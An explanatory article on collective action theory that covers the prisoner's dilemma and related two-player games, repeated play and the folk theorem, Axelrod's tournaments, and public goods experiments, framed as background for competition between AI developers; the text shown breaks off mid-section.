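# Collective action theory: the prisoner's dilemma, public goods, the commons and coordination, and which of them fits competition in AI

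## What a collective action problem is

Collective action theory is the study of why people, firms or states that would all gain from joint effort or shared restraint often fail to achieve it, and what helps them succeed. It draws on economics, political science and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to explain the behaviour of trade unions, fishing fleets and states in arms races, and have since applied it to the companies and states competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI).

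Splitting a restaurant bill is a small example of a collective action problem. For *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004) invited groups of six people to lunch at a restaurant near the Technion, a university in Israel. Each guest received 80 shekels (about $20) for turning up and wrote down an order without speaking to the others. In four groups, the diners knew they would each pay for their own meal, and they ordered food costing 37.3 shekels on average. In four other groups, they knew they would split the bill evenly, and the average rose to 50.9 shekels. People spent more when the bill was split, even though 80% of the diners who were asked beforehand preferred to pay individually.

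An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose six diners can each order an extra dish that costs 60 shekels and is worth 40 to the person eating it, so nobody would order it at full price. If they split the bill equally, a diner who orders the dish adds 10 shekels to her own share and 10 to each of the other five. She comes out 30 ahead, however many of the others order it too. But if all six order it, each pays 60 shekels for something worth 40 and ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had.

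Real diners might order less out of consideration for the rest of the table. To test this, Gneezy and colleagues ran another version in which each diner paid a sixth of her own meal and the experimenters paid the rest. Her price was the same as when the bill was split, but her order cost the other guests nothing. Spending averaged 57.4 shekels, which was not significantly higher than the split-bill average. This is weak evidence against the idea that consideration for others restrains spending, since only twelve people took part in this version.

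The restaurant example closely fits the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. A group has a collective action problem when every member does better if all of them take some action than if none does, but their conflicting interests threaten to leave everyone worse off than if all had acted. The entry distinguishes this from a coordination problem, in which people lack information but have no conflict of interest, like two friends who want to meet but don't know where. Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, uses a looser test, under which a collective action problem exists when rational egoists are unlikely to succeed in cooperating to promote their common interests. This can include cases in which everyone wants the same outcome but is unsure what the others will do.

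### The basic vocabulary

A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as each of the six diners. The payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices. For example, a diner gets 30 shekels if she is the only one who orders the extra dish. Her best reply is the choice that gives her the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other five skip the dish, her best reply is to order it, and the same is true if the other five order it. Game theorists use the term "dominant strategy" for a choice that is best whatever the others do.

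A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. When all six diners have ordered, one who cancels saves 10 shekels but gives up a dish worth 40, so the six orders form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as a binding pact among all six to skip the dish. An externality is a cost or benefit that a choice imposes on people who did not make it, such as the 50 shekels that each order adds to the other diners' combined shares.

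An externality alone does not make a collective action problem, because the people harmed may have no part in the choice. Whether a situation qualifies depends partly on who counts as a player, as in the encyclopedia entry's example of climate change. If the players are nations that last for centuries, the definition applies, because all of them end up worse off than if they had all limited their emissions. If the players are individuals alive today, the old and rich among them would not gain from general restraint, because most of the harm they cause falls on the young and on poor people not yet born.

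### Five games from four payoffs

Most of the theory's models start with two players and two choices. Cooperating means making the choice that serves the group if everyone makes it, and defecting means making the other choice. If two diners split the bill, cooperating means skipping the 60-shekel dish and defecting means ordering it, which adds 30 shekels to each share. Each player has four possible payoffs, which are conventionally labeled T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for cooperating together, P (punishment) for defecting together, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. The table gives one diner's payoffs, and the other diner's mirror them.

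| | Other diner cooperates | Other diner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Diner cooperates | R = 0 | S = −30 |
| Diner defects | T = 10 | P = −20 |

To choose a move, a player needs only to compare T with R in case the other cooperates, and P with S in case the other defects. These two comparisons determine the number and type of Nash equilibria, as *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) sets out for two-player games in general. Comparing R with P shows whether mutual cooperation is better for the players than mutual defection. Together, the three comparisons distinguish five games.

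| Game | Order of payoffs | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects and the other cooperates (either way round) |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both cooperate |

The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random with set probabilities; the stag hunt and chicken have one each. The games' names vary by field. Biologists often call chicken the hawk-dove or snowdrift game, and political scientists call the stag hunt an assurance game. There are also more symmetric games than these five. Four unequal payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways, but swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each ranking into another, which leaves 12 distinct games. *How individuals learn to take turns* takes the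 same number from the game-theory literature. One of the other games closely resembles the stag hunt, except that a player who defects alone does worse than players who defect together (R > P > T). *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists it separately, as a plain coordination game.

With the dish worth 40 shekels, the two diners are in a prisoner's dilemma, but a different value can put them in a different game. If the dish is worth v, a diner gains v − 30 by ordering it, whatever the other does. For any v between 30 and 60, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 30, the dish is worth less than half its price, so neither diner orders it, and the game is harmony. Above 60, the dish is worth more than its full price, so both diners order it and prefer that outcome, and the game is deadlock. No value of v produces a stag hunt or a game of chicken, because the gain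 from ordering never depends on the other diner's choice. In a stag hunt, a player gains by defecting only if the other defects, and in chicken, only if the other cooperates.

Oye (1985) notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that when a game is played only once, the order of the payoffs can in theory affect the likelihood of cooperation, but their size cannot. Size can matter when the game is repeated. Oye, a political scientist writing about relations between states, proposed two conditions for situations in which cooperation is desirable but not automatic. The players must prefer joint cooperation to joint defection (R > P), and each must prefer defecting alone to cooperating alone (T > S). The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken all meet both conditions. But the diners' game also meets them when the dish is worth 20 shekels (T = −10, S = −30), although neither diner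 then has any reason to order it. Comparing T with R and P with S is a safer test, because those are the payoffs a player actually chooses between.

Oye also warned against applying the three dilemmas too quickly. An observer who sees conflict should first ask whether the parties have any common interest. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred an arms race to arms control, their rivalry would have been a deadlock, and there would have been no failure of cooperation to explain. An observer who sees cooperation should likewise ask whether anyone stood to gain by defecting. This advice is hard to follow because observers can see what players do far more easily than how they rank outcomes, and joint defection is an equilibrium of three of the five games.

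### Four kinds of goods

Economists also classify the goods that people share or compete for by whether anyone can keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Use depletes the good | Use does not deplete the good |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can exclude users | Private good: a restaurant meal | Club good: a theatre performance |
| Nobody can exclude users | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea | Public good: street lighting |

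In practice, whether people can be excluded depends on cost. A town could fence off its lit streets and charge for entry, but the fences and guards would cost more than the lighting is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, whether people can be excluded and whether their use leaves less for others also bear on different motives. People who can't be excluded can free-ride, enjoying the good while leaving its cost to others. If their use takes nothing away from anyone else, free-riding can also seem harmless, which removes one reason not to do it.

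Whether a good is public or private does not determine which game people play. The restaurant meal is a private good, but the diners' interests conflicted because of the rule for sharing the bill. Tax-funded health care is a similar case on a larger scale. A hospital could turn away people who have not paid, and one patient's treatment is not available to another, but everybody still has a reason to evade the tax. Public goods problems need not be prisoner's dilemmas. Taylor objects to the widespread assumption that they are, and argues that many are better modelled as stag hunts or games of chicken. If he is right, some cooperation is more likely in those cases than the prisoner's dilemma implies, even without repetition.

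### Where the models came from

The philosopher David Hume described the problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. In 1833 the economist William Forster Lloyd asked why cattle on common pasture were stunted and the grass barer than in the enclosed fields beside it. Paul Samuelson defined public goods mathematically in 1954, as goods whose total output each person consumes. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) was the first book-length study of free-riding. The biologist Garrett Hardin made Lloyd's overgrazed pasture famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Thomas Schelling came to the subject from bargaining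 and military strategy, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he studied how people form expectations of what others will do when their best choices depend on each other's. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma from two people to any number. It opens with an ice hockey player who had told *Newsweek* that he wore no helmet because the others wore none, and that nobody would mind if the league forced them all to.

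In a multipolar trap, each competitor sacrifices something they all value to avoid falling behind. They end up roughly where they started, except that all of them have lost what they gave up. In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "Moloch" to whatever drives such traps. People who argue from multipolar traps or Moloch borrow these models, often without saying which one. Which remedy could work depends on the model. A credible promise to cooperate can be enough in a stag hunt, but it gives the other side no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and it serves no purpose in a deadlock.

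## The prisoner's dilemma, played once and repeatedly

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, wanted to know whether real people would settle on a Nash equilibrium. They persuaded two colleagues to play, 100 times in a row, a game whose only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than they could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the claim that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

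The two colleagues were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. Williams cooperated in 78 of the 100 rounds and Alchian in 68, and in 60 rounds both did, although in theory both should have defected every time. The economist Barkley Rosser, in an account published on Econlib (2013), says that Williams tried cooperating first, that Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and that their cooperation broke down just before the end.

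One pair of players is weak evidence about people in general, and several later experiments found little cooperation even when the players met repeatedly. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found more cooperation than those experiments did, and attributed the difference mainly to economists and psychologists using different methods.

Albert Tucker, who had supervised John Nash's doctorate, later made up a story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a short one on a lesser charge. Cooperating means staying silent, which helps the other suspect and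 not the police.

### One round

The usual payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is her dominant strategy, and Bob's as well, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Ann needs to know only her own payoffs to see that defecting is better for her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, so it makes no difference whether she thinks Bob is rational, selfish or kind.

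For the same reason, talking beforehand does not help. Suppose Bob promises to cooperate. If Ann believes him, she defects to get 5, and if she doesn't, she defects to avoid getting 0. Understanding the problem doesn't help them either. They can agree that they would both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, but each still gains 1 or 2 points by defecting, depending on what the other does.

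Letting one player move first doesn't solve the problem either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, and who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first. He expects his neighbour to take the help and return nothing, so he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests because they don't trust each other.

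Some philosophers dispute that defecting is always the rational choice. If Bob thinks much as Ann does, they argue, then her own decision is evidence about his. Suppose he makes the same choice as she does with probability r, whichever she makes. She can then expect 3r from cooperating and 5 − 4r from defecting, so cooperating looks better once r is above 5/7, or about 71%. The standard reply is that Ann's choice does not cause Bob's, so whatever he has decided, she still gets more by defecting. Philosophers remain divided, but the argument for cooperating would only apply to players who have good reason to believe they think alike.

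Unlike a promise, a penalty changes the payoffs. If a court fines every defector, a fine above T − R = 2 makes cooperating the better reply to cooperation, and a fine above P − S = 1 makes it the better reply to defection. A fine of 2.5 does both. A fine of 1.5 makes cooperating the better reply only to defection, which turns the game into chicken. Ann would now cooperate with a defector, but she would still defect against a cooperator. If the court catches only one defector in four, and the players go by average payoffs, the fine must exceed 8 to make cooperating the better reply in both cases.

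A binding contract can have the same effect. Suppose Ann and Bob can each sign an agreement to cooperate that takes effect only if both sign. If Bob signs, Ann gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If he refuses, signing doesn't change her payoff. Both therefore have reason to sign, provided somebody will enforce the agreement.

### Repeating the game

When players expect to meet again, they can enforce an agreement themselves by withholding future cooperation. How well this works depends on how much they value future payoffs, measured by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. A player may discount the future out of impatience or because the game might end before the next round. If impatience alone makes a player value the next round at 0.9 of this one, and the player thinks there is a 90% chance of reaching it, then δ = 0.9 × 0.9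 = 0.81.

Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate until either defects, and then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". If Ann cooperates in every round, her payoffs are worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

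δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual numbers, this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. If Ann defects, she gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 1/2, those later losses are worth 2 points today, so she breaks even.

The threat is credible because joint defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Once Ann expects Bob to defect forever, her best reply is to do the same, so she loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Nash had worked out much of this by 1952. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, he described grim trigger and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, and that a chance of the game ending has the same effect as a rate of interest.

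Repetition also changes which game the players are playing. Suppose that δ = 0.8 and that Ann and Bob each choose between two plans for the whole series, grim trigger and permanent defection. The table shows Ann's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted.

| | Bob plays grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays grim trigger | 3 | 0.8 |
| Ann always defects | 1.8 | 1 |

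Grim trigger is now the best reply to grim trigger, and permanent defection is the best reply to permanent defection, which makes the game a stag hunt. Ann's best plan now depends on what she expects Bob to do, so talking can help, which it couldn't in a single round. Two players who are patient enough to cooperate may still keep defecting, only because each expects the other to defect.

### A known last round

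All of this assumes that the players never know which round is the last. If they know that the game will end after round 100, neither can punish the other for what happens in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) write in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that with a fixed end, the only equilibrium has both players defecting in every period.

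People don't usually play this way. Alchian and Williams knew that they had 100 rounds and still cooperated for most of them, and in long games people behave much the same whether or not they know the length, apart from the last few rounds. One explanation, which David Kreps and colleagues published in 1982, is that a little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation until close to the end. If Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob will return whatever treatment he gets, she has a reason to cooperate. Bob then has a reason to cooperate too, to keep her thinking so, even if he is entirely calculating. Nash suggested a simpler explanation at the time of the Alchian and Williams experiment, which is that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

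Cooperation can unravel even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end. If the chance of another round declines over time, it may eventually become permanently too low for future punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting. If both players can work out when that will happen, each expects the other to defect from that point on, and the backward reasoning starts there. This reasoning requires both players to make the same calculation and to trust each other to have made it, which is a lot to assume of two firms or two governments.

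### Good and bad equilibria

When the game has no known end and the players are patient enough, steady cooperation is one of many equilibria. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold them to if they respond as well as they can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P = 1, because Ann can always get at least 1 by defecting. Under the theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than their minimum can arise in an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strict version, in which it must always be in the players' interest to carry out their threats. This version holds for every two-player game, and for larger groups if there is a way to reward those who punish.

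Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose that Bob defects in every third round and cooperates in the other two, while Ann always cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Bob averages about 3.7 points a round and Ann averages 2. Ann gets less than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation, but more than the 1 she would get if both defected, so she accepts the arrangement if she is patient enough. Other equilibria waste some of the possible gains. For example, the players might take turns defecting, which gives them about 2.5 each. With these payoffs, a discount factor of only 1/4 is enough to sustain that pattern. Defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

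The folk theorem shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without an outside enforcer. It doesn't predict what they will do, and repeated play doesn't ensure that they will find a good equilibrium or agree on which one they want.

### Defections that come to light late

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that each player sees a defection before the next round begins. Suppose instead that a defection stays hidden until m rounds have passed. Ann can then collect T for m rounds before Bob retaliates, and her payoffs from defecting are worth

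T(1 − δᵐ) / (1 − δ) + δᵐP / (1 − δ).

Comparing this with R / (1 − δ) gives the condition for cooperation:

δᵐ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual payoffs, δᵐ must be at least 1/2. If a defection takes four rounds to detect, δ must be at least the fourth root of 1/2, or about 0.84.

| Rounds before a defection comes to light | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
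| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In other words, the players must care at least half as much about the round in which retaliation begins as about the present one. Better inspection therefore helps sustain cooperation, as greater patience does, and a government that cannot make its rival more patient may still be able to shorten the delay before retaliation. The formula also assumes that the defector only gains points while the defection stays secret. If a few hidden rounds are enough to win the contest outright, retaliation comes too late however patient the players are. This possibility matters for AI developers who can conceal their progress.

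### Axelrod's tournaments

The folk theorem leaves open how a player should behave toward an opponent whose strategy is unknown. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod investigated this by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. *Notes on Axelrod’s Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) explains that each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The program that scored highest was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit for tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first when they designed their programs.

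Tit for tat won without ever outscoring the opponent it was playing, because it had high-scoring matches with many different programs. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and it is easy to understand. In the first tournament, the eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places.

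Players must value the future more to sustain cooperation under a more forgiving strategy. Against grim trigger, Ann must care enough about the future to fear permanent defection. Against tit for tat, she can defect, accept one round of punishment while she cooperates, and then defect again. This alternation pays her 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless her discount factor δ is at least (T − R) / (R − S) = 2/3. A discount factor of 0.6 would therefore be enough to keep her cooperating against grim trigger but not against tit for tat.

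Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and Ann defects by accident. Bob copies her in the next round, she copies him in the one after, and they keep retaliating in turn until another accident interrupts them. Over a long game, even a tiny error rate lowers their average payoff to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25 per round, the same as if both chose at random. Without errors, they would get 3. In a later tournament where every move had a 10% chance of being altered, tit for tat came sixth out of 21.

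One remedy is to let some defections pass. The political scientist Per Molander calculated how often a player can do this without making it profitable for others to defect more. With the usual payoffs, his formula gives one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry prints 25%, which doesn't match the formula it quotes.) Another remedy is the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones kept appearing, with some chance of error in every move. In 90% of their runs the population ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated in about 92% of those runs. The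 strategy's weakness is that it cooperates with a permanent defector every other round.

Results also depend heavily on who else takes part. In 2004 and 2005 other researchers staged anniversary tournaments, and in the one closest to Axelrod's original design, tit for tat finished 14th out of 50. In another, a team from the University of Southampton entered more than half of the 223 programs. Most of its programs recognised the team's chosen winner from an opening sequence of moves, let it exploit them, and defected against everyone else. When Bruce Linster simulated evolution among simple strategies that made no mistakes, grim trigger usually came to make up more than half of the population. A single accidental defection makes grim trigger defect forever, so it would do badly if players made mistakes.

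Later work supports part of Axelrod's lesson, but not the claim that tit for tat is best. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak proved that when the future matters enough and nobody makes mistakes, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate are among the hardest for a group of newcomers to displace. Many strategies besides tit for tat fit that description. Axelrod's advice to be easy to understand has held up worst, since the top two programs in the anniversary replication were considerably more complicated than tit for tat.

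### More than two players

When there are only two players, retaliation falls on the one who defected. In a larger group, a player who retaliates by ceasing to cooperate usually hurts everyone. If one member out of twenty defects and the rest defect in response, the nineteen who had cooperated suffer too. They would all be better off overlooking the defection, which makes the threat of retaliation harder to believe.

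If the group does carry out the threat, a single defector can end cooperation for all of them. Under grim trigger, every member's discount factor must reach the threshold, so cooperation depends on the least patient member. If each member independently has a 95% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 90% in a group of two, 60% in a group of ten and 36% in a group of twenty. Larger groups are also more likely to see a defection by mistake. If each player has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, the first mistake comes on average after about 50 rounds in a pair and after between five and six in a group of twenty.

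A group could tolerate a few defectors and retaliate only when their number passes some limit. This protects cooperation from a single mistake, but it also lets some members defect without consequence. Molander analysed such strategies and found conditions under which the stable result is a mixture, with some players cooperating as long as enough others do and the rest never cooperating. In some situations, a group can't safely tolerate even one defector. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a group in which every member but one disarms. The armed member can then subjugate the others and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

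Punishing only the player who defected avoids these problems, but the other players have to know who it was. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, studied players who cannot see one another's choices and observe only a shared, partly random result. They showed that the folk theorem still holds if the players can act in ways that make one player's defection affect the result differently from another's. Three firms that have agreed to limit their output of an identical product may not meet this condition if they can see only the market price, which falls in the same way whichever firm cheats.

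### When a situation is a prisoner's dilemma

People often apply the name to any case in which competitors do something they all regret. It fits only if the following conditions hold.

1. Each player does better by defecting when the others cooperate (T > R). A player who would keep to an agreement as long as the others did is in a stag hunt, and may need only reassurance.
2. Each player also does better by defecting when the others defect (P > S). If joint defection is so bad that a player would rather give way, the game is chicken.
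3. Every player prefers joint cooperation to joint defection (R > P). Regret voiced in public is weak evidence of this, since a player who is content with the contest has reasons to claim otherwise.
4. The conditions hold for each player separately, because rivals can value the same outcomes differently. There is one near miss with the same result. If Ann has no wish to exploit a cooperator but knows that Bob will defect regardless, she defects too, to protect herself.
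5. The payoffs already include everything the players care about, such as fines, contracts, reputation, conscience and concern for the others. A player who would feel worse about cheating than the gain is worth does not have T > R.
6. The players choose only once, or they cannot make later rounds count. If they meet repeatedly with no known end, and see defections soon enough for δᵐ to reach (T − R) / (T − P), each round on its own may still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the series as a whole is not.

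## Public goods and free-riding

According to Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on public goods, a group should keep adding units of such a good until the total benefit of one more unit to all members equals that unit's cost. Everyone's benefit counts because a whole street can use the same lamp, whereas the buyer of a private good such as a loaf of bread compares the price only with her own benefit. Samuelson traced the theory behind this condition to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

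An experiment by Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott, which Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes in a survey of laboratory work, shows how the condition works. Ten people could buy units of a shared good at $1.30 each. For five of them, one more unit was worth 0.44 − 0.011q dollars when the group already had q units. For the other five, it was worth 0.276 − 0.008q. The ten benefits add up to

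5(0.44 − 0.011q) + 5(0.276 − 0.008q) = 3.58 − 0.095q,

which equals $1.30 when q = 24. The group does best with 24 units, but no selfish member would buy even one. The first unit costs its buyer $1.30 and is worth at most 44 cents to her, while most of the $3.58 goes to the other nine.

A government could tax the ten and buy the units for them, but it would need to know what the good is worth to each. Under one scheme, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, members report their benefits and the government buys the amount that meets Samuelson's condition. Each member then pays her reported benefit from the last unit, multiplied by the number of units. A member who values the good highly and says so pays 17.6 cents for each of 24 units, or $4.22. If she claims to value it as little as the other five do, the group buys 23 units and she pays 9.2 cents for each, or $2.12. She saves $2.11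 and gives up a unit worth about 18 cents to her. The other members have the same reason to understate their benefits, and if they all do, the group buys too little. If payments don't depend on the reports, anyone who wants the good can instead exaggerate her benefit at the others' expense.

### Four players with 20 tokens each

Most experiments use a simpler game in which every unit of the good is worth the same. Four people hold 20 tokens each and decide how many to give to a common project. Every token given returns 0.4 to each of the four, whoever gave it, so a player ends up with

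20 − own gift + 0.4 × (sum of all four gifts).

The table shows what Ann gets if each of the others gives everything or nothing.

| Others who give all 20 | Ann keeps her 20 | Ann gives her 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, Ann gets 12 more by keeping her tokens than by giving them, so keeping is her dominant strategy. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20, and if all four give, each ends with 32. The corner entries are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 44 > R = 32 > P = 20 > S = 8.

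The general condition depends on the number of people, n, and the return per person on each token, a. A giver loses money on her own gift if a is less than 1. The group as a whole gains from it if the n returns together exceed the token, which means that a is greater than 1/n. There is a dilemma only when both hold:

1/n < a < 1.

With four players, the return must lie between 0.25 and 1 for the game to be a dilemma. Below 0.25, a gift destroys value and all four prefer that nobody gives, so the game is a deadlock. Above 1, each player profits from her own gift, and the game is harmony.

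### When selfish people supply some of the good

In this game a selfish player gives nothing, because each token she gives returns at most 0.4 to her. But the first lamp on a dark road is usually worth more than the tenth, and someone may be willing to pay for the first one by themselves. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses a general model that allows for this, and shows that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium under very weak assumptions.

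Suppose four people again have 20 each, but each now scores her situation by multiplying the money she has left by the amount of the good. Giving a little more raises her score only while she has more money left than there is of the good. If nobody else gives, she gives 10. If the other three give 4 each, she also gives 4, so this is the equilibrium. The group then has 16 units of the good, and each person's score is 16 × 16 = 256. If they had all given 10, they would have had 40 units and a score of 10 × 40 = 400 each. So the group gets some of the good, but less than half of the best amount.

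Now suppose a government taxes each person equally and spends the money on the same good.

| Tax per person | Public spending | Private gifts | Total supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Until the tax reaches 4, people cut their gifts by exactly what they pay in tax, and the total does not change. Economists call this crowding out. Public spending adds to the total only after private giving has stopped. A transfer of income between givers can also leave the total unchanged. If Ann loses 3 and Bob gains 3, she gives 1, he gives 7, and the total is still 16. If the transfer is 6, she stops giving and the total rises to 16.5. Bergstrom and colleagues found that, in general, small redistributions among contributors leave the supply unchanged, while larger ones alter it by changing who contributes.

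Complete crowding out depends on people caring only about the total given, not their own contribution to it. Bernheim (1986) argued that this assumption has "untenable implications". Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in this model the share of people who give falls to zero as the economy grows. This does not fit even the most basic facts about charity, and he concluded that any realistic model needs other motives for giving. One candidate is the "warm glow" people get from the act of giving. Someone who gives for that reason won't treat a tax as a full substitute for her own gift, so public spending will crowd out only part of it. Uncertainty also weakens the result. Barbieri and Malueg found that when givers do not know everything about one another, crowding out can be complete, partial or more than complete.

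### Sum, weakest link and best shot

So far, the amount of the good has been the sum of what people contribute, as with donations to a lighting fund. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other ways that efforts can combine. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine and will publish the recipe, the first success serves everyone and the others add nothing.

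The rule can change the game even when the effort required is the same. Suppose two players each decide whether to make an effort that lowers their own payoff by 3. Under the sum rule, each effort gives each player a benefit of 2. Under the weakest-link rule, each player gets a benefit of 4 if both make the effort and none otherwise. Under the best-shot rule, each player gets a benefit of 4 if at least one of them makes the effort.

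| Rule | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weakest link | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| Best shot | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Close to chicken |

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free-ride, because a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The game is a stag hunt only if the good is worth more to each player than her own contribution costs. In that case, a player holds back only if she expects another to, but with more players, the fear that someone will hold back can be hard to overcome. If a landowner on a hill values the sea wall at 2, she won't spend 3 on her stretch, and the others will flood unless they pay her to build it.

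Under the best-shot rule, each player wants the other to do the work but would rather do it herself than go without. The game resembles chicken, except that R equals S, because a player who makes the effort gains nothing extra if the other does too. Their payoffs add up to 5 if one makes the effort and to 2 if both do, so they need to settle who does it. If the effort costs more than the good is worth to either player alone, they also need a way to share the cost. At a cost of 5, for example, neither would act, although one effort would bring them benefits worth 8 in total.

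Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with players who moved one after the other. As predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Moving in turn makes both results easier to understand. A first player who contributes under the weakest-link rule gives the second a reason to match her, whereas under the best-shot rule the first player can contribute nothing and leave the second to contribute.

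### What people do in the laboratory

Economists and sociologists have run the sum version many times. Ledyard's survey opens with a simple experiment in which four students get $5 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, but the four typically put in between $8 and $12 of their $20, or 40% to 60%. Contributions fall with repetition. In the experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott, where the best possible outcome was 24 units, the ten participants bought 8.8 units on average in the first round and 2.1 in the fifth.

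How far contributions fall depends on the return. In 1984 Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas had groups of four and ten play ten rounds, with each player getting back either 0.3 or 0.75 for each unit contributed. Ledyard reports the average contributions as a share of what the players had.

| Return per person | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 57% |

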